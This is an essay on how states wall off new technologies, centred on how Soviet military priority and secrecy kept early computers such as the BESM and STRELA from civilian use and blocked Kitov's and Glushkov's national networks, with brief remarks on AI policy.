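# State compartmentalisation of new technologies, from Soviet computing to AI

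## What it means for a state to wall off a technology

Compartmentalisation is the practice of restricting knowledge or use of a technology to approved groups. States do it most often with inventions that matter in war. When Soviet engineers built their first electronic computers in the early 1950s, designers of nuclear weapons and missiles used nearly all the machines' working time, leaving little for civilian science. In the same years, American firms were already moving computers into business offices. By the 1980s, Soviet industry lagged far behind the West in computing. How much of the lag came from compartmentalisation is debatable, because rival ministries also worked without common standards and factories struggled with quality. Governments now face a related choice about how far to keep the most capable AI models, and the processing capacity behind them, in military or secret hands.

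### Two practices under one name

"Compartmentalisation" covers two quite different arrangements. One is need-to-know compartmentalisation, which limits what each person inside a single project can learn. Y-12 was a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. A letter on each worker's badge there determined whom they could talk to. Workers with a "D" could talk only to others with a "D", those with an "A" could talk to anyone, and coloured armbands marked the areas of the buildings that each person could enter, according to a history from Y-12 (2014). The Nuclear Museum says construction workers and junior engineers learned only what their own task required.

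An agency that wants to keep something from foreigners also has to keep it from many of its own people, because spies and leakers can reveal only what they have access to. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) call concealment from foreigners external secrecy and concealment from an agency's own people internal secrecy, and argue that external secrecy depends on internal secrecy.

Civil-military separation applies to whole sectors of the economy. The armed forces and their suppliers get their own institutes, factories, technical standards and users, and everyone else gets what remains. A chemist in a civilian institute may be unable to use a computer because the institute has none, not because she failed a security check. *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch 2001), a history of early Soviet computing, describes an invisible "Iron Curtain" inside the country between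 military and civilian uses of the computer.

A state can impose either secrecy or separation without much of the other. The Manhattan Project applied need-to-know rules severely, yet it ran on contracts with civilian universities and industrial firms. Some Soviet defence laboratories, by contrast, were closed to outsiders but let the scientists inside exchange ideas fairly freely. The historian David Holloway, whom Gerovitch cites, calls them "islands of intellectual autonomy". Soviet computing had both secrecy and separation, but it is interesting as a case mostly because of the separation.

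### Four instruments

States build such a separation with four instruments, and often use several of them together.

Classification is a legal marking that makes it an offence to pass information to people without clearance. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed the department of computing machines at the Moscow Mechanical Institute, submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers to a publisher. Glavlit, the agency that guarded state secrets in print, refused to allow its publication. Maiorov said he had worked entirely from published Soviet and foreign literature and had left out the designs and parameters of Soviet devices. After two years he appealed to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. The ministry that built computers then agreed that the book could come out if the Military Publishing House issued it as a classified publication, and the Party accepted this.

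A priority claim gives the armed forces first access to something scarce, and it needs no secrecy. During the First World War, the American War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres so that war plants would have enough (Ding and Dafoe, 2023, *Engines of power*). A board can drop such a rule as soon as the shortage ends, so a priority claim is the easiest of the four to undo.

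Separate industries are much harder to undo. In 1958 the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow built the M-40, a computer for the first Soviet anti-missile system. A few months later it finished the M-20, a general-purpose machine. The M-40 ran at 40,000 operations per second and the M-20 at 20,000. Gerovitch cites the pair as evidence that Soviet design organisations made different types of computer for defence and for everyone else. Two machines are weak evidence about a whole industry, and a specialised control computer may well be faster at its one job than a general machine. Still, once two lines of equipment exist, their designers, spare parts and programs can diverge without anyone deciding they should.

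The last instrument is control over private use or export. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put all aspects of atomic energy under a five-member civilian commission. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. From 1949 to 1994, Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Export controls could also apply to allies. In the 1960s the United States stopped France from buying a CDC 6600, the fastest computer then on the market, and in 1966 France signed an agreement to share computing research with the Soviet Union.

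### What a state hopes for and what it risks

The most obvious aim is to deny the technology to rivals. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the American leaders of the atomic programme expected secrecy to keep Germany and Japan from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons, so that neither would have reason to speed up its own work or send spies and saboteurs. They also expected it to let the Allies use the bomb with maximum surprise. Secrecy could serve these aims only for a limited time, and it was never complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) draws attention to the number of leak investigations in the project's official history. That number depends on how hard the security officers looked as well as on how much got out. The officers traced most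 of the leaks to carelessness or ignorance.

*Double or Nothing?* (2020), a working paper from the University of Maryland, extends the case for denial to newer technologies with both civilian and military uses, including artificial intelligence. It argues that private firms in the United States and allied countries develop most of this technology and keep it in digital formats that spread easily, and that a competitor who obtained it could transform its armed forces. If this is right, a state has more reason to worry about the technology spreading, but an effective wall would also have to enclose a large part of the civilian economy.

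A state may also want to prevent misuse by its own citizens or by small groups. This is a major concern with fissile material, but it can hardly have mattered for a Soviet computer of the 1950s, which filled a room and calculated missile trajectories.

Walling off a technology also concentrates resources on it. After Hiroshima the Soviet government set up a Special Committee for the atomic bomb, and soon afterwards separate committees for rocketry and radar. Each had virtually unlimited funding and the authority to take materials and people from any sector of the economy. By the end of 1948 the directorate that managed the atomic project employed 55,000 people, not counting construction workers, and had research contracts with more than 100 institutions. Finance Ministry officials complained that the directorate did not even submit accounts. Soviet scientists produced the bomb in 1949, so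 the method worked for that purpose.

Joseph and Poznansky argue that secrecy can also help researchers test risky ideas, a benefit unrelated to foreigners. They model a researcher with such an idea and a manager who would share the blame if it went wrong. In an open agency, the manager learns of the idea at the outset and refuses even a pilot study for fear of the political consequences. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the pilot quietly, though this places a greater burden on the researcher, and go to the manager only if the results are good. In the model, a manager may therefore choose not to monitor staff even when monitoring is free and perfect, because knowing about the work would oblige her to stop it. Their cases are the CORONA reconnaissance satellite, which succeeded, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt at mind control, which became a scandal. The argument supports small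 secret teams at the start of a project. It gives much less support to closing off a whole sector for decades, and Joseph and Poznansky observe that even secretive agencies may share information more widely as a project matures.

The first risk of walling off a technology is that people who could have helped one another do not. Two Soviet organisations, one in the Academy of Sciences and one in a ministry, began building rival computers in 1950. In 1955 an engineer on the Academy's side complained, "We know more about foreign scientific research than about the domestic one". Gerovitch thinks it quite possible that ministry officials used classification as a pretext for hiding technical details from their competitors. Any state that lets its agencies classify information will find it hard to tell honest uses of that power from self-serving ones.

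The larger risk is the loss of spillovers, the benefits that work in one sector brings to another that did not pay for it. Civilian firms lose what military laboratories have learned, and the armed forces lose whatever civilian firms would have invented if they had been able to work on the technology. According to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit organisation for technology policy, the researcher Jay Stowsky concludes that sharing information about dual-use technology now serves security better than shielding it. In his view, shielding threatens the commercial lead of American firms and leaves the United States and its allies less secure.

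### Why the kind of technology may matter

Stowsky's conclusion can hardly hold for every technology alike. Nobody proposes to improve thermonuclear warheads by opening them to private firms. Ding and Dafoe, a political scientist and a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, offer a way to tell the cases apart. They draw on the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, which has three features:

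- It has great scope for continual improvement, enough to support a whole line of research.
- It is pervasive: many sectors use it, for many different purposes.
- It has strong complementarities with other technologies, meaning that its full benefits arrive only when related technologies change too.

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Factories gained fully from it only after machine-tool makers designed equipment in which each machine had its own motor. The computer is another example. Within the armed forces alone, its capacity to process large amounts of data is useful for targeting, supply and code-breaking.

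Many important technologies fail the test. Nuclear fission changed world politics, but its military use is essentially limited to nuclear weapons. Submarines served mainly as platforms for weapons. Aircraft engines have improved for a century and have both civilian and military uses, but the range of those uses is limited. Ding and Dafoe point out that one can speak of the computerisation of an army but that there is no equivalent word for engines.

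Each of the three features gives a reason to expect a wall to do more damage around a general-purpose technology than around a narrow one. Such a technology improves largely through use, and the civilian economy has many more uses for it than the armed forces do, so a wall cuts it off from most of the people who would have found its faults and its possibilities. Because the technology is pervasive, the losses fall on industry as a whole, including the plants that make weapons. Complementarities make the damage slow to repair. Programmers, suppliers of peripheral equipment and managers who know how to reorganise an office around a computer appear only where there are computers to work with, so a government that opens the wall after twenty years still has to wait for them. Little of this applies to a narrow technology. Ding and Dafoe note, for example, that a state can keep up its nuclear arsenal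 without a strong civilian nuclear industry.

The hypothesis is that a state loses more by walling off a general-purpose technology than by walling off a narrow one, and that its armed forces bear part of the loss. This goes further than Ding and Dafoe, who claim that armed forces with better connections to a strong civilian industry gain more from a general-purpose technology. They test this on electricity and acknowledge the limits of a single case, but they do not measure the effects of secrecy. A weak civilian industry and a closed military sector are different conditions, even if both leave the armed forces with little to draw on.

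Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, who both study international politics, disagree with Ding and Dafoe. They have suggested that general-purpose technologies spread quickly from leading countries to lagging ones and so narrow the gaps between their armed forces. If they are right, a leading state has much to protect, and a wall that slows the spread may be worth serious drawbacks. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a dynamo is far from electrifying an army. They argue that a rival that copies the invention still lacks the engineers and suppliers to exploit it, so the wall is less useful and has greater drawbacks than it seems.

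Military money helped to create some general-purpose technologies. Both American and Soviet computers began as products of military research, but the American ones moved into civilian use sooner. Walling off a technology may therefore do little harm in the first years and a great deal later. The hypothesis that separation holds a technology back would be weakened if the Soviet lag turned out to have unrelated causes, or if a closed military sector had kept pace with its rivals for decades on its own resources.

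### The Soviet institutions

The Academy of Sciences ran many of the leading Soviet research institutes, including the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology. Each industrial ministry ran the factories in its own branch of industry. The ministries also had their own design bureaus, so they competed with the Academy in designing computers and were better placed to mass-produce them. The Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers ruled on disputes between the two. Defence work had priority over civilian work for money, staff and parts. Much of it was done in closed institutes, where research was secret and employees needed clearance.

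The main dates run as follows:

- September 1948: The Academy founds the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology, which immediately receives three government assignments, two on long-range missiles and one on anti-aircraft fire.
- January 1950: The government secretly orders two competing projects for a large digital computer, one at the Academy's institute and one at a ministry's Special Design Bureau No. 245.
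- December 1951: Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev, 12 designers and 15 technicians, completes the MESM, the first Soviet computer to store its own program.
- October 1955: At a conference in Darmstadt, West Germany, a Soviet delegation announces that the country has high-speed digital computers. The Soviet press carries the news only later.
- 1961: The government moves the Academy's computer institute to the State Committee on Radioelectronics, a defence-industry agency. The plaque by the front door goes on naming the Academy.
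- 1967: The Soviet Union and its allies begin work on the ES EVM, a family of mainframe computers compatible with IBM's System/360.
- 1971: The new five-year plan provides for a reduced version of OGAS, Viktor Glushkov's proposed national computer network for managing the economy. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, follows this and similar proposals through the Party and government offices that debated and revised them.

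## How the military claimed the first Soviet computers, 1948 to 1958

In October 1947 Mikhail Lavrentiev, the leading Soviet expert on the mathematics of explosions, told a general meeting of the Academy of Sciences that the country risked falling behind the West in "machine mathematics", and proposed a special institute for it. Eleven months later the Academy founded the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology. Besides its three government assignments on missiles and anti-aircraft fire, the institute took contracts from military organisations, such as calculations for the targeting systems of bombers. For this work it used analogue devices, which represent a number by a physical quantity such as a voltage or the angle of a shaft. Digital computing began elsewhere, in two small laboratories with hardly any backing.

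### Two small machines

Sergei Lebedev, who directed an electrical engineering institute in Kiev, built the MESM in a war-damaged former monastery building outside the city. The president of the Ukrainian Academy, a biologist with no part in defence research, saw little use for computers and gave Lebedev little help.

*Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) prints the secret minutes of a January 1951 meeting at which Lebedev described the machine to his institute's council. Malinovsky was a Kiev computer engineer who knew and admired Lebedev, so his judgements need some caution, but the minutes date from the time. The chairman, I. T. Shvetz, praised the work but said that it was not the most important at the Academy and that the Academy's money would shrink that year. Lebedev replied that the only effective way to stop a long-range rocket was to send another rocket at it, and that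 a computer could work out where the two would meet. The council resolved that the machine was of great importance to Soviet defence.

The MESM solved its first simple problem in November 1950, about a year before it went into regular operation. Its first real job was to compute 585 values of a probability distribution, which took two and a half hours. Artillery specialists used the resulting table to improve the accuracy of their guns. Dates for the first Soviet computers vary between accounts, and the computing magazine Communications of the ACM describes the little information available as partly contradictory.

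Isaak Bruk's laboratory at the Energy Institute in Moscow built the M-1 with nine designers and technicians. One of them remembered the project as "semi-legal", almost a private hobby of Bruk's. The M-1 performed 15 to 20 operations a second and had a memory of 256 words. Bruk's team used captured German components to fill gaps in its supplies.

Bruk found one powerful customer, Sergei Sobolev, who ran the mathematics of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme at the Institute of Atomic Energy. Sobolev's group became the M-1's first users in early 1952. When the machine needed new vacuum tubes, which were extremely scarce, Bruk sent an engineer named Alexander Zalkind to the factory in Leningrad that made them. The factory's senior engineer threw him out. Zalkind then telephoned a number Sobolev had given him and gave the password, the name of a flower. Two days later the same engineer shook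 his hand and let him pick out 300 tubes. Zalkind told this story long afterwards and may have embellished it, but it fits what Gerovitch reports from other sources about Sobolev's authority to get whatever he needed. A laboratory without such a patron would presumably have had to keep waiting for tubes.

### The decree of January 1950

The central government had accepted the missile argument a year before Lebedev tried it on his council. Lavrentiev reportedly wrote to Stalin about the importance of digital computing for defence. Lebedev submitted an official report listing possible uses of the MESM in nuclear physics, jet propulsion, radar and aviation. A commission under Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician who worked on both nuclear weapons and missiles, inspected the Moscow institute about a year after it was founded. It concluded that digital computing was advancing quickly in the West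 and getting very little attention in the Soviet Union.

The secret decree of January 1950 assigned one large computer, the BESM, to the Academy's institute and the other, the STRELA, to Special Design Bureau No. 245, under the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction. Stalin asked for the names of people personally responsible for each machine. The Academy named Lavrentiev and Lebedev, and the ministry named Mikhail Lesechko and Iurii Bazilevskii.

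Funding followed almost at once. Lavrentiev became director of the institute in March 1950 and brought Lebedev in to head a laboratory. The institute received funds for 100 new posts and moved into a large building that the Academy had put up in a hurry. By April 1952 Lebedev's laboratory alone had almost 150 employees, compared with 60 in the whole institute in 1948.

The ministry's team had an advantage because the ministry controlled the supply of the special cathode-ray tubes that both designs needed for fast memory. According to Malinovsky, it gave them only to its own bureau. Lebedev had designed the BESM for up to 10,000 operations a second. Without the tubes, he had to store numbers as sound pulses travelling through columns of mercury, which slowed the machine to about the speed of the STRELA, 2,000 operations a second. He got the tubes around the end of 1954, and the BESM then averaged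 8,000. Both teams were working for the state and expected military customers, but the ministry's control of the tubes kept the BESM from running at full speed for most of two years.

Malinovsky also reports that, at the April 1951 review of the two projects, Bazilevskii told the reviewers that the STRELA could solve all the Soviet Union's mathematical problems in four months, so the faster BESM was unnecessary. He was promoting his own machine, but the claim makes sense only if one thinks of the country's need for computing as a fixed list of difficult calculations.

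The ministry won, and the factory built seven STRELA computers. The STRELA had 6,200 tubes, drew 150 kilowatts and covered 300 square metres, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The historical article *Strela-1, the First Soviet computer* (2006) calls the machine "a political success but a technological failure".

Most of the machines went straight to weapons work. In 1953 a STRELA went to Keldysh's Division of Applied Mathematics, which the government had created to do the mathematics for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Three more went to new Ministry of Defence computing centres. The ministry set these up after a favourable report on Western computing by Anatolii Kitov, who later proposed a national computer network. Another went to the bureau designing Moscow's anti-missile defences. Before the large machines were ready, Keldysh's mathematicians travelled to Kiev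 to use the MESM, carrying out nearly 50 million operations on three programs between November 1952 and July 1953.

### Who got the hours

In February 1955 the Council of Ministers created the Computation Centre of the Academy of Sciences, the only computing facility of the 1950s that was even ostensibly civilian. It had one STRELA and one BESM. Malinovsky says both ran around the clock and still could not keep up with the problems people brought to them.

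In September the Academy appointed a commission to settle disputes over the machines. It recommended that at least 20% of computer time go to "general", meaning unclassified, scientific problems. Gerovitch, who worked from the Academy's archives, found that this was hardly followed. He does not say how much time civilian scientists received, and the closest thing to an estimate comes from the cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked on the BESM in the mid-1950s. Grechko recalled that Igor Kurchatov's nuclear weapons programme used the machine by day and Sergei Korolev's missile designers used it by night, leaving the rest of Soviet science perhaps five minutes for astronomy and half an hour for the chemical industry. He was speaking some forty years later and evidently for effect, so his figures give only a general impression.

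The commission consisted entirely of leading defence researchers. They lost nothing if civilians did not use the 20%, and each had calculations of his own that could fill it. They often quietly divided the hours among themselves. When they disagreed, it was over which weapons calculation should come first.

Keldysh sat on the commission and was also one of the largest users of the computer time it allotted. For December 1955 it gave his division 140 hours. He objected in a formal letter, calling the allotment "clearly insufficient" and his division's calculations more important than most of the others at the centre. He asked for at least 50 hours a week, or about 220 over the month, nearly 60% more than the commission had allotted. The division had apparently been using a STRELA of its own since 1953, so these hours would have been in addition to its time on that machine.

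If both machines at the centre had run without a fault for every hour of December, they would have supplied 1,488 hours, and 20% of that is just under 300. The true figure must have been lower, because machines with thousands of vacuum tubes broke down often. A single military customer was therefore asking for at least three-quarters of the time the rule would have reserved for all unclassified science.

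Disputes of this kind went up to the government. Lists of problems, with the hours proposed for each, reportedly went every week to Nikolai Bulganin, the head of the Soviet government, for approval. He presumably chose between weapons programmes, since no one in the process was responsible for representing the chemists or the astronomers.

Some civilian projects did get computer time. The MESM calculated the stability of the thousand-kilometre power line from the Kuibyshev hydroelectric station to Moscow, and was later used for work on the station's generators. Bruk's second computer, the M-2, did calculations for the dams at Kuibyshev and on the Volga under a special government order. These were huge state projects with powerful sponsors. A civilian problem could reach a computer if the government gave it the same priority as weapons, but ordinary factories and university departments had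 no such access.

Scarcity accounts for part of this. With so few machines and an arms race under way, many governments would have put the bomb first, and the American government had put weapons first too. In 1952 Lebedev and Keldysh counted three large digital computers under construction in the Soviet Union, against 11 working and 10 more under construction in the United States. American weapons laboratories could use all the computer time they wanted and still leave machines for others. But the Soviet shortage was partly a choice. Central control over the production and distribution of computers gave defence a near-monopoly of access, as Gerovitch puts it, so civilian demand could not increase production.

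### Why the computer stayed a calculator

People could not ask to use computers they did not know existed. In August 1951 the newspaper *Izvestiia* ran an article about calculating machines, and two officials complained about it for opposite reasons. Lavrentiev told the Party's Central Committee that it would make foreign readers think Soviet computing was about ten years behind American computing. The year before, he had told his own staff that the lag was 10 to 15 years. Petr Parshin, the minister whose bureau was building the STRELA, complained that the press was giving away state secrets. He asked for and obtained a ban on any mention of calculating machines in newspapers, on radio, on television or in cinemas without his ministry's knowledge.

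In December 1954 Dmitrii Panov, the deputy director of the Academy's institute, tried to persuade the authorities to drop the policy. He wrote that denying that the Soviet Union had computers was almost like denying that it had railways, and that nobody abroad would believe it. He added that the policy helped Western spies, because the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies would have to turn to the West for help with computers. His report was classified and had little effect for almost a year.

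Secrecy kept outsiders away from the machines, and an ideological campaign discouraged insiders from proposing new uses for them. The campaign targeted cybernetics, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1948 theory that control and communication work on the same principles in animals, machines and societies. Wiener and his followers compared the brain to a digital computer. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Gerovitch's popular essay in *Nautilus*, traces the campaign to a May 1950 article by Boris Agapov, the science editor of a literary newspaper. Agapov seems to have known little about cybernetics beyond what he read in an issue of *Time*. He mocked thinking machines and American businessmen who wanted computers to process economic information. Other writers took the article as a signal from the authorities and copied its accusations, and libraries withdrew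 Wiener's book.

The critics approved of computers for automation and scientific calculation, but condemned comparisons between machines and minds and the use of such comparisons in biology and the social sciences. Soviet computer specialists therefore left cybernetics to the philosophers and presented the computer as a purely technical device for calculation. In their secret report of 1952, Lebedev and Keldysh called analogies between computer and brain "totally absurd". Specialists wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". The Russian editor of Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission".

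Gerovitch argues that this strategy protected the computer but limited its uses. Most economists, biologists and sociologists, who might have found other uses for it, lacked the clearance to see one. The mathematicians who had clearance had good reason not to suggest anything beyond calculation.

American manufacturers soon sold computers to businesses as well as to the armed forces. Businesses mostly needed them for payrolls, stock lists and bills rather than differential equations. This work took only simple arithmetic on each record, but there were enormous numbers of records. Manufacturers and business users together turned the computer from a mathematical instrument into an electronic data-processing machine. Nobody in the Soviet Union could do the same in the early 1950s, because factories could not buy computers and Agapov had ridiculed the idea of using them for economic information.

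Secrecy and military priority probably mattered more than ideology. Gerovitch judges that clearance rules and silence shut out civilian uses more effectively than the controversy over cybernetics did. The dates support him. In August 1955 the journal *Problems of Philosophy*, which had attacked cybernetics, published an article defending it. The commission that divided up the Academy's machines first met after that, and Keldysh wrote his letter four months later. By then people could praise cybernetics in print, but civilian scientists still could not get their 20%.

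### Did the closed laboratories protect the field?

Holloway, writing about physics, called the closed laboratories "islands of intellectual autonomy", meaning that political control was looser there and that scientists could talk freely. The best example dates from 1949, when a purge like the one that had just destroyed Soviet genetics threatened relativity and quantum mechanics. Physicists at the Academy reportedly stopped it by pointing out that the bomb required both theories. Loren Graham, another historian of Soviet science, agrees that science sometimes offered a refuge, but he thinks lavish state funding contributed more to its successes than freedom did.

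Computing offers some support for both men. The government kept funding the STRELA and the BESM throughout the campaign against cybernetics. The three men who signed the 1955 article came from military computing, and they had read Wiener in the classified sections of military research libraries after ordinary libraries had withdrawn his work. The state had branded Bashir Rameev's father an "enemy of the people", and an institute had expelled Rameev as a student, but the ministry's secret bureau still hired him and made him deputy to the chief designer of the STRELA.

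Other evidence suggests that the closed sector was not always a refuge. Bruk looked for talented graduates whose personnel files barred them from secret work, because he did not want staff whose clearances would restrict him. That was how he recruited Nikolai Matiukhin, another son of an "enemy of the people", who could not get into graduate school and who became the chief designer of the M-1. Bruk's open laboratory thus took in people whom the closed sector excluded. Ideology also affected secret work. At the closed meeting in Kiev in January 1951, Shvetz asked Lebedev not to speak of "logic operations", because a machine could not perform them. Shvetz may only have thought the term wrong, but Gerovitch describes advice of this kind as ideological caution, since logic was the philosophers' subject. The sentence about absurd analogies with the brain was in a secret report, which no newspaper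 critic would have read.

Researchers also shared ideas freely only within their own groups. When Lebedev, who had explained the MESM to his rivals in detail, went to see the STRELA, its builders showed it to him packed in cases. Lev Gutenmakher, who headed another laboratory at Lebedev's own institute, built a computer without vacuum tubes in such secrecy that hardly anyone learned how it worked.

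The argument about money is hard to dispute as an account of how the field got started. Before the decree Lebedev had a damaged building and a sceptical Academy, and two years after it he had a staff of almost 150. But it does not follow that civilians had to be kept out. The government could have paid for the BESM and still enforced the 20%, though this would have meant fewer weapons calculations each month. It is easy to see why Bulganin did not accept that in 1955, when the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile were in development. The arrangement is harder to defend in each later year, because it stayed in place as the machines multiplied.

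Holloway's argument is weakest on what computers were for. Protection covered computers used for calculation and the people who ran them for that purpose. At a discussion of cybernetics in Bruk's institute in 1954, Mikhail Kartsev, an engineer on the M-1 and M-2, said that he and his colleagues were less interested in military applications than in wider ones. Matiukhin named economics, citing the business use of computers in the United States and arguing that a socialist country, which planned its whole economy, had even more reason to use them. In 1957 Kartsev took charge of a control computer for radar systems, and Matiukhin joined a group designing a computer network for air defence. Both spent the rest of their careers mainly on military machines. Bruk's laboratory did not begin work on the M-5, a computer for economic applications, until the late 1950s.

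## Why Soviet military computing centres stayed closed to the economy

By the late 1950s the Ministry of Defence had several computing centres, and one of the officers who ran them, Colonel Anatoly Kitov, wanted economic planners to use them too. In May 1954 he had founded the ministry's Computing Centre No. 1, which *The 60th Anniversary of Computing Center Number 1* (Kitov and Prikhodko, 2014) describes as a secret military unit. He and two others signed the 1955 article in defence of cybernetics. The last third of his 1956 book on electronic computers covered uses other than arithmetic, such as managing production and translating between languages.

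Much of the detail about Kitov comes from people close to him. His son and the daughter of the mathematician Viktor Glushkov wrote a joint biography of the two men (Kitov and Kitova). Their judgements are generous, but they had the family archives, and other accounts agree with theirs on the main events.

### Two letters to Khrushchev

In 1958 Kitov sketched a "Unified State Network of Computing Centres" in a cheap brochure for the general public. On 7 January 1959 he sent it with a letter to Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Party and the government. Kitov proposed that the state stop running the economy by "manual and personal" methods and use computers and mathematical models instead, gradually joining the computers into one national network. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, he acknowledged that automation would drastically reduce an administrative staff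 of close to a million.

Khrushchev passed the letter to Leonid Brezhnev, who liked it and set up a commission under Aksel Berg, an engineer-admiral who strongly supported cybernetics. The leadership accepted everything in the letter except the network, which it did not think the country needed. Kitov and Kitova report that historians of Soviet computing believe the letter spurred computer production. The January letter was about the economy, and no general had yet had to decide whether to share anything.

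In the autumn Kitov wrote to Khrushchev again, this time with a plan that included the army and became known as the "Red Book". The Virtual Computer Museum's *The Unified State Network of Computing Centers*, a survey of his publications, describes it as a project for ending the country's lag in building and adopting computers, both in the armed forces and in the economy. Kitov began the letter by sharply criticising a number of leaders, above all in the Ministry of Defence, for their slowness in adopting computers. In the main part he proposed a single network of "dual-purpose" centres.

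Kitov's proposed network would join all the country's computer centres, most of which were military, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. Gerovitch said in an interview that Kitov wanted the centres underground and devoted mainly to processing military information. Because such centres had to be large enough for a war, they would have spare capacity in peacetime, which economists would use for their own problems. If war threatened, every computer in the network would switch to military work.

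Kitov assumed that military computers would sit idle in peacetime because he was thinking of centres that would handle reports and orders during a war. Weapons designers, who had been fighting over computer hours at the Academy of Sciences only four years earlier, needed long calculations for bombs and missiles all year round. In return for sharing its machines, Kitov offered the army the use of civilian computers in an emergency. This arrangement would have been worse for the planners, who would have lost their computers just when the country had to reorganise its industry for war.

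### What the generals objected to

A commission under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky reviewed the plan, which Kitov presented to about two dozen listeners, mostly generals. He later said that his criticism of how the country used computers had put them off. They called the project irrational because "it was not permissible to mix military and civil tasks". In *Our Common Course*, a tribute to Kitov, Vladimir Levin of the Russian Academy of Sciences also attributes the rejection to the higher army authorities.

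The Party then expelled Kitov, and the ministry removed him as the centre's deputy head for science. He soon left the army.

Kitov did not quite believe the generals' reason. He thought senior Party officials feared losing their jobs to computers. He may have been right about some of them, but he was guessing at the motives of people who had mostly not heard him speak. His punishment probably had more to do with his criticism of the ministry than with the idea of sharing military computers, since his January letter had also proposed a national network and nobody had punished him for it. In 1961, two years after Kitov's expulsion, Berg printed an article by him in *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* that again proposed regional computing centres joined in a nationwide network for managing the economy. The idea was evidently still respectable, although Kitov was no longer asking the army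 for its computers.

Whatever their other motives, the generals had reasonable objections. Economists and clerks without clearance would have had to send work to secret underground sites, and the lines that carried their data would have given spies a starting point for finding those sites. The ministry would also have had to trust that a centre busy with planning calculations could switch to war work within minutes. Kitov might have answered that the army could separate the users by giving them different hours or different machines, but there is no sign that the commission discussed this.

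### The networks the army built

The armed forces were meanwhile building networks for themselves. The History of Computing (2020), a podcast, goes back to a radar network around Moscow in the early 1950s. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet military had computer networks for three tasks:

- Air defence: Radar stations reported the positions of aircraft, and computers combined the reports so that commanders could direct interceptors. Matiukhin, from Bruk's laboratory, worked on machines for this network.
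- Missile defence: At a test range in Kazakhstan, radars more than 100 kilometres apart sent their measurements to the M-40 computer, which guided an interceptor towards the incoming warhead. In March 1961 the system destroyed the warhead of a ballistic missile in flight.
- Space surveillance: Computers by Kartsev, Matiukhin's former colleague, processed radar data on satellites passing over the country.

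Each of these networks had its own specialised computers and programs, so engineers could not easily connect them. Some were linked later, when radars first used to track satellites also began to give warning of missile attacks. Civilian institutes had no connection to any of the networks.

Separation was easier to justify for computers that tracked aircraft than for Computing Centre No. 1. Tracking computers had to respond within seconds, day and night, and economic work could have delayed them when a bomber appeared. A centre that did calculations to order could postpone a job until the evening. Kitov's scheme would have made most sense for centres of this kind and for command centres with little peacetime traffic, but the generals' rule against mixing tasks applied equally to all three.

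### The economists ask again

In 1963 the government founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow to work out a computerised system for managing the whole economy. The institute had no building of its own and no computer. Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), drawing on the memoirs of the institute's director, Nikolai Fedorenko, describes how its economists approached the leaders of the Ministry of Defence in the mid-1960s. The ministry was building a computer network, and the economists asked for it to be converted to both military and civilian use. The officials replied that they got as much money for technology as they asked for, while the economists got nothing, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

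Fedorenko published his memoirs more than thirty years after the ministry turned him down, and he had no reason to make its reply sound better than it was. The reply he reports concerned money rather than secrecy. The government gave the ministry whatever it wanted for weapons, and officials feared that a network that also served planners would have to compete for funds as a civilian project. If the reply is genuine, the ministry would have had reason to refuse even if every economist in the institute had held a security clearance.

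The institute got its first computer in 1967, a slow Ural-14B with little memory, and had to install it in a local high school. Because the machine was so weak, the institute linked it to a more powerful one at its Leningrad branch, and the two computers were its first "network". The institute's own building was not ready until the mid-1970s. By then the institute had dropped the management system from its programme and turned to mathematical models of the ideal plan.

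Other civilian organisations were not much better off. In 1968 there were nine computers in the whole of Lithuania. Organisations with a computer did not share it, and a "computer centre" rarely had more than one machine. The American Central Intelligence Agency overestimated Soviet civilian computing. In February 1964 it sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics, including plans for a "Unified Information Net", to about a hundred officials, and by 1966 it had counted 350 Soviet computer centres that might become nodes of the network. Baltic Worlds attributes the mistake to the CIA's reading Soviet enthusiasts as though they spoke for the government. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see for himself, and the only modern automated plant he could find was one that bottled champagne.

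### Glushkov's national system

Viktor Glushkov was in a much stronger position than Kitov had been. He was a mathematician who had solved a generalised form of one of David Hilbert's famous problems, and in 1956 he had taken over Lebedev's former computing laboratory in Kiev. He made it into the Institute of Cybernetics, which became the country's largest centre of its kind. In 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then deputy head of the government, told him to design a computer system for managing the national economy, which became OGAS, the All-State Automated System of Management.

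To prepare his design, Glushkov visited or studied more than a thousand enterprises and offices, including factories, mines, railways, airports and the planning agencies. The design had tiers that followed the structure of the state. At the bottom, 20,000 centres in factories and other organisations would record what was produced, used and delivered. They would send the data to large centres in the main industrial cities (about 100 according to Kitov and Kitova, hundreds according to New East Digital Archive). The large centres would exchange messages over fast lines, and a central node at the top would serve the planners. The data would stay distributed among the centres, and planners would use mathematical models to compare versions of the plan before choosing one.

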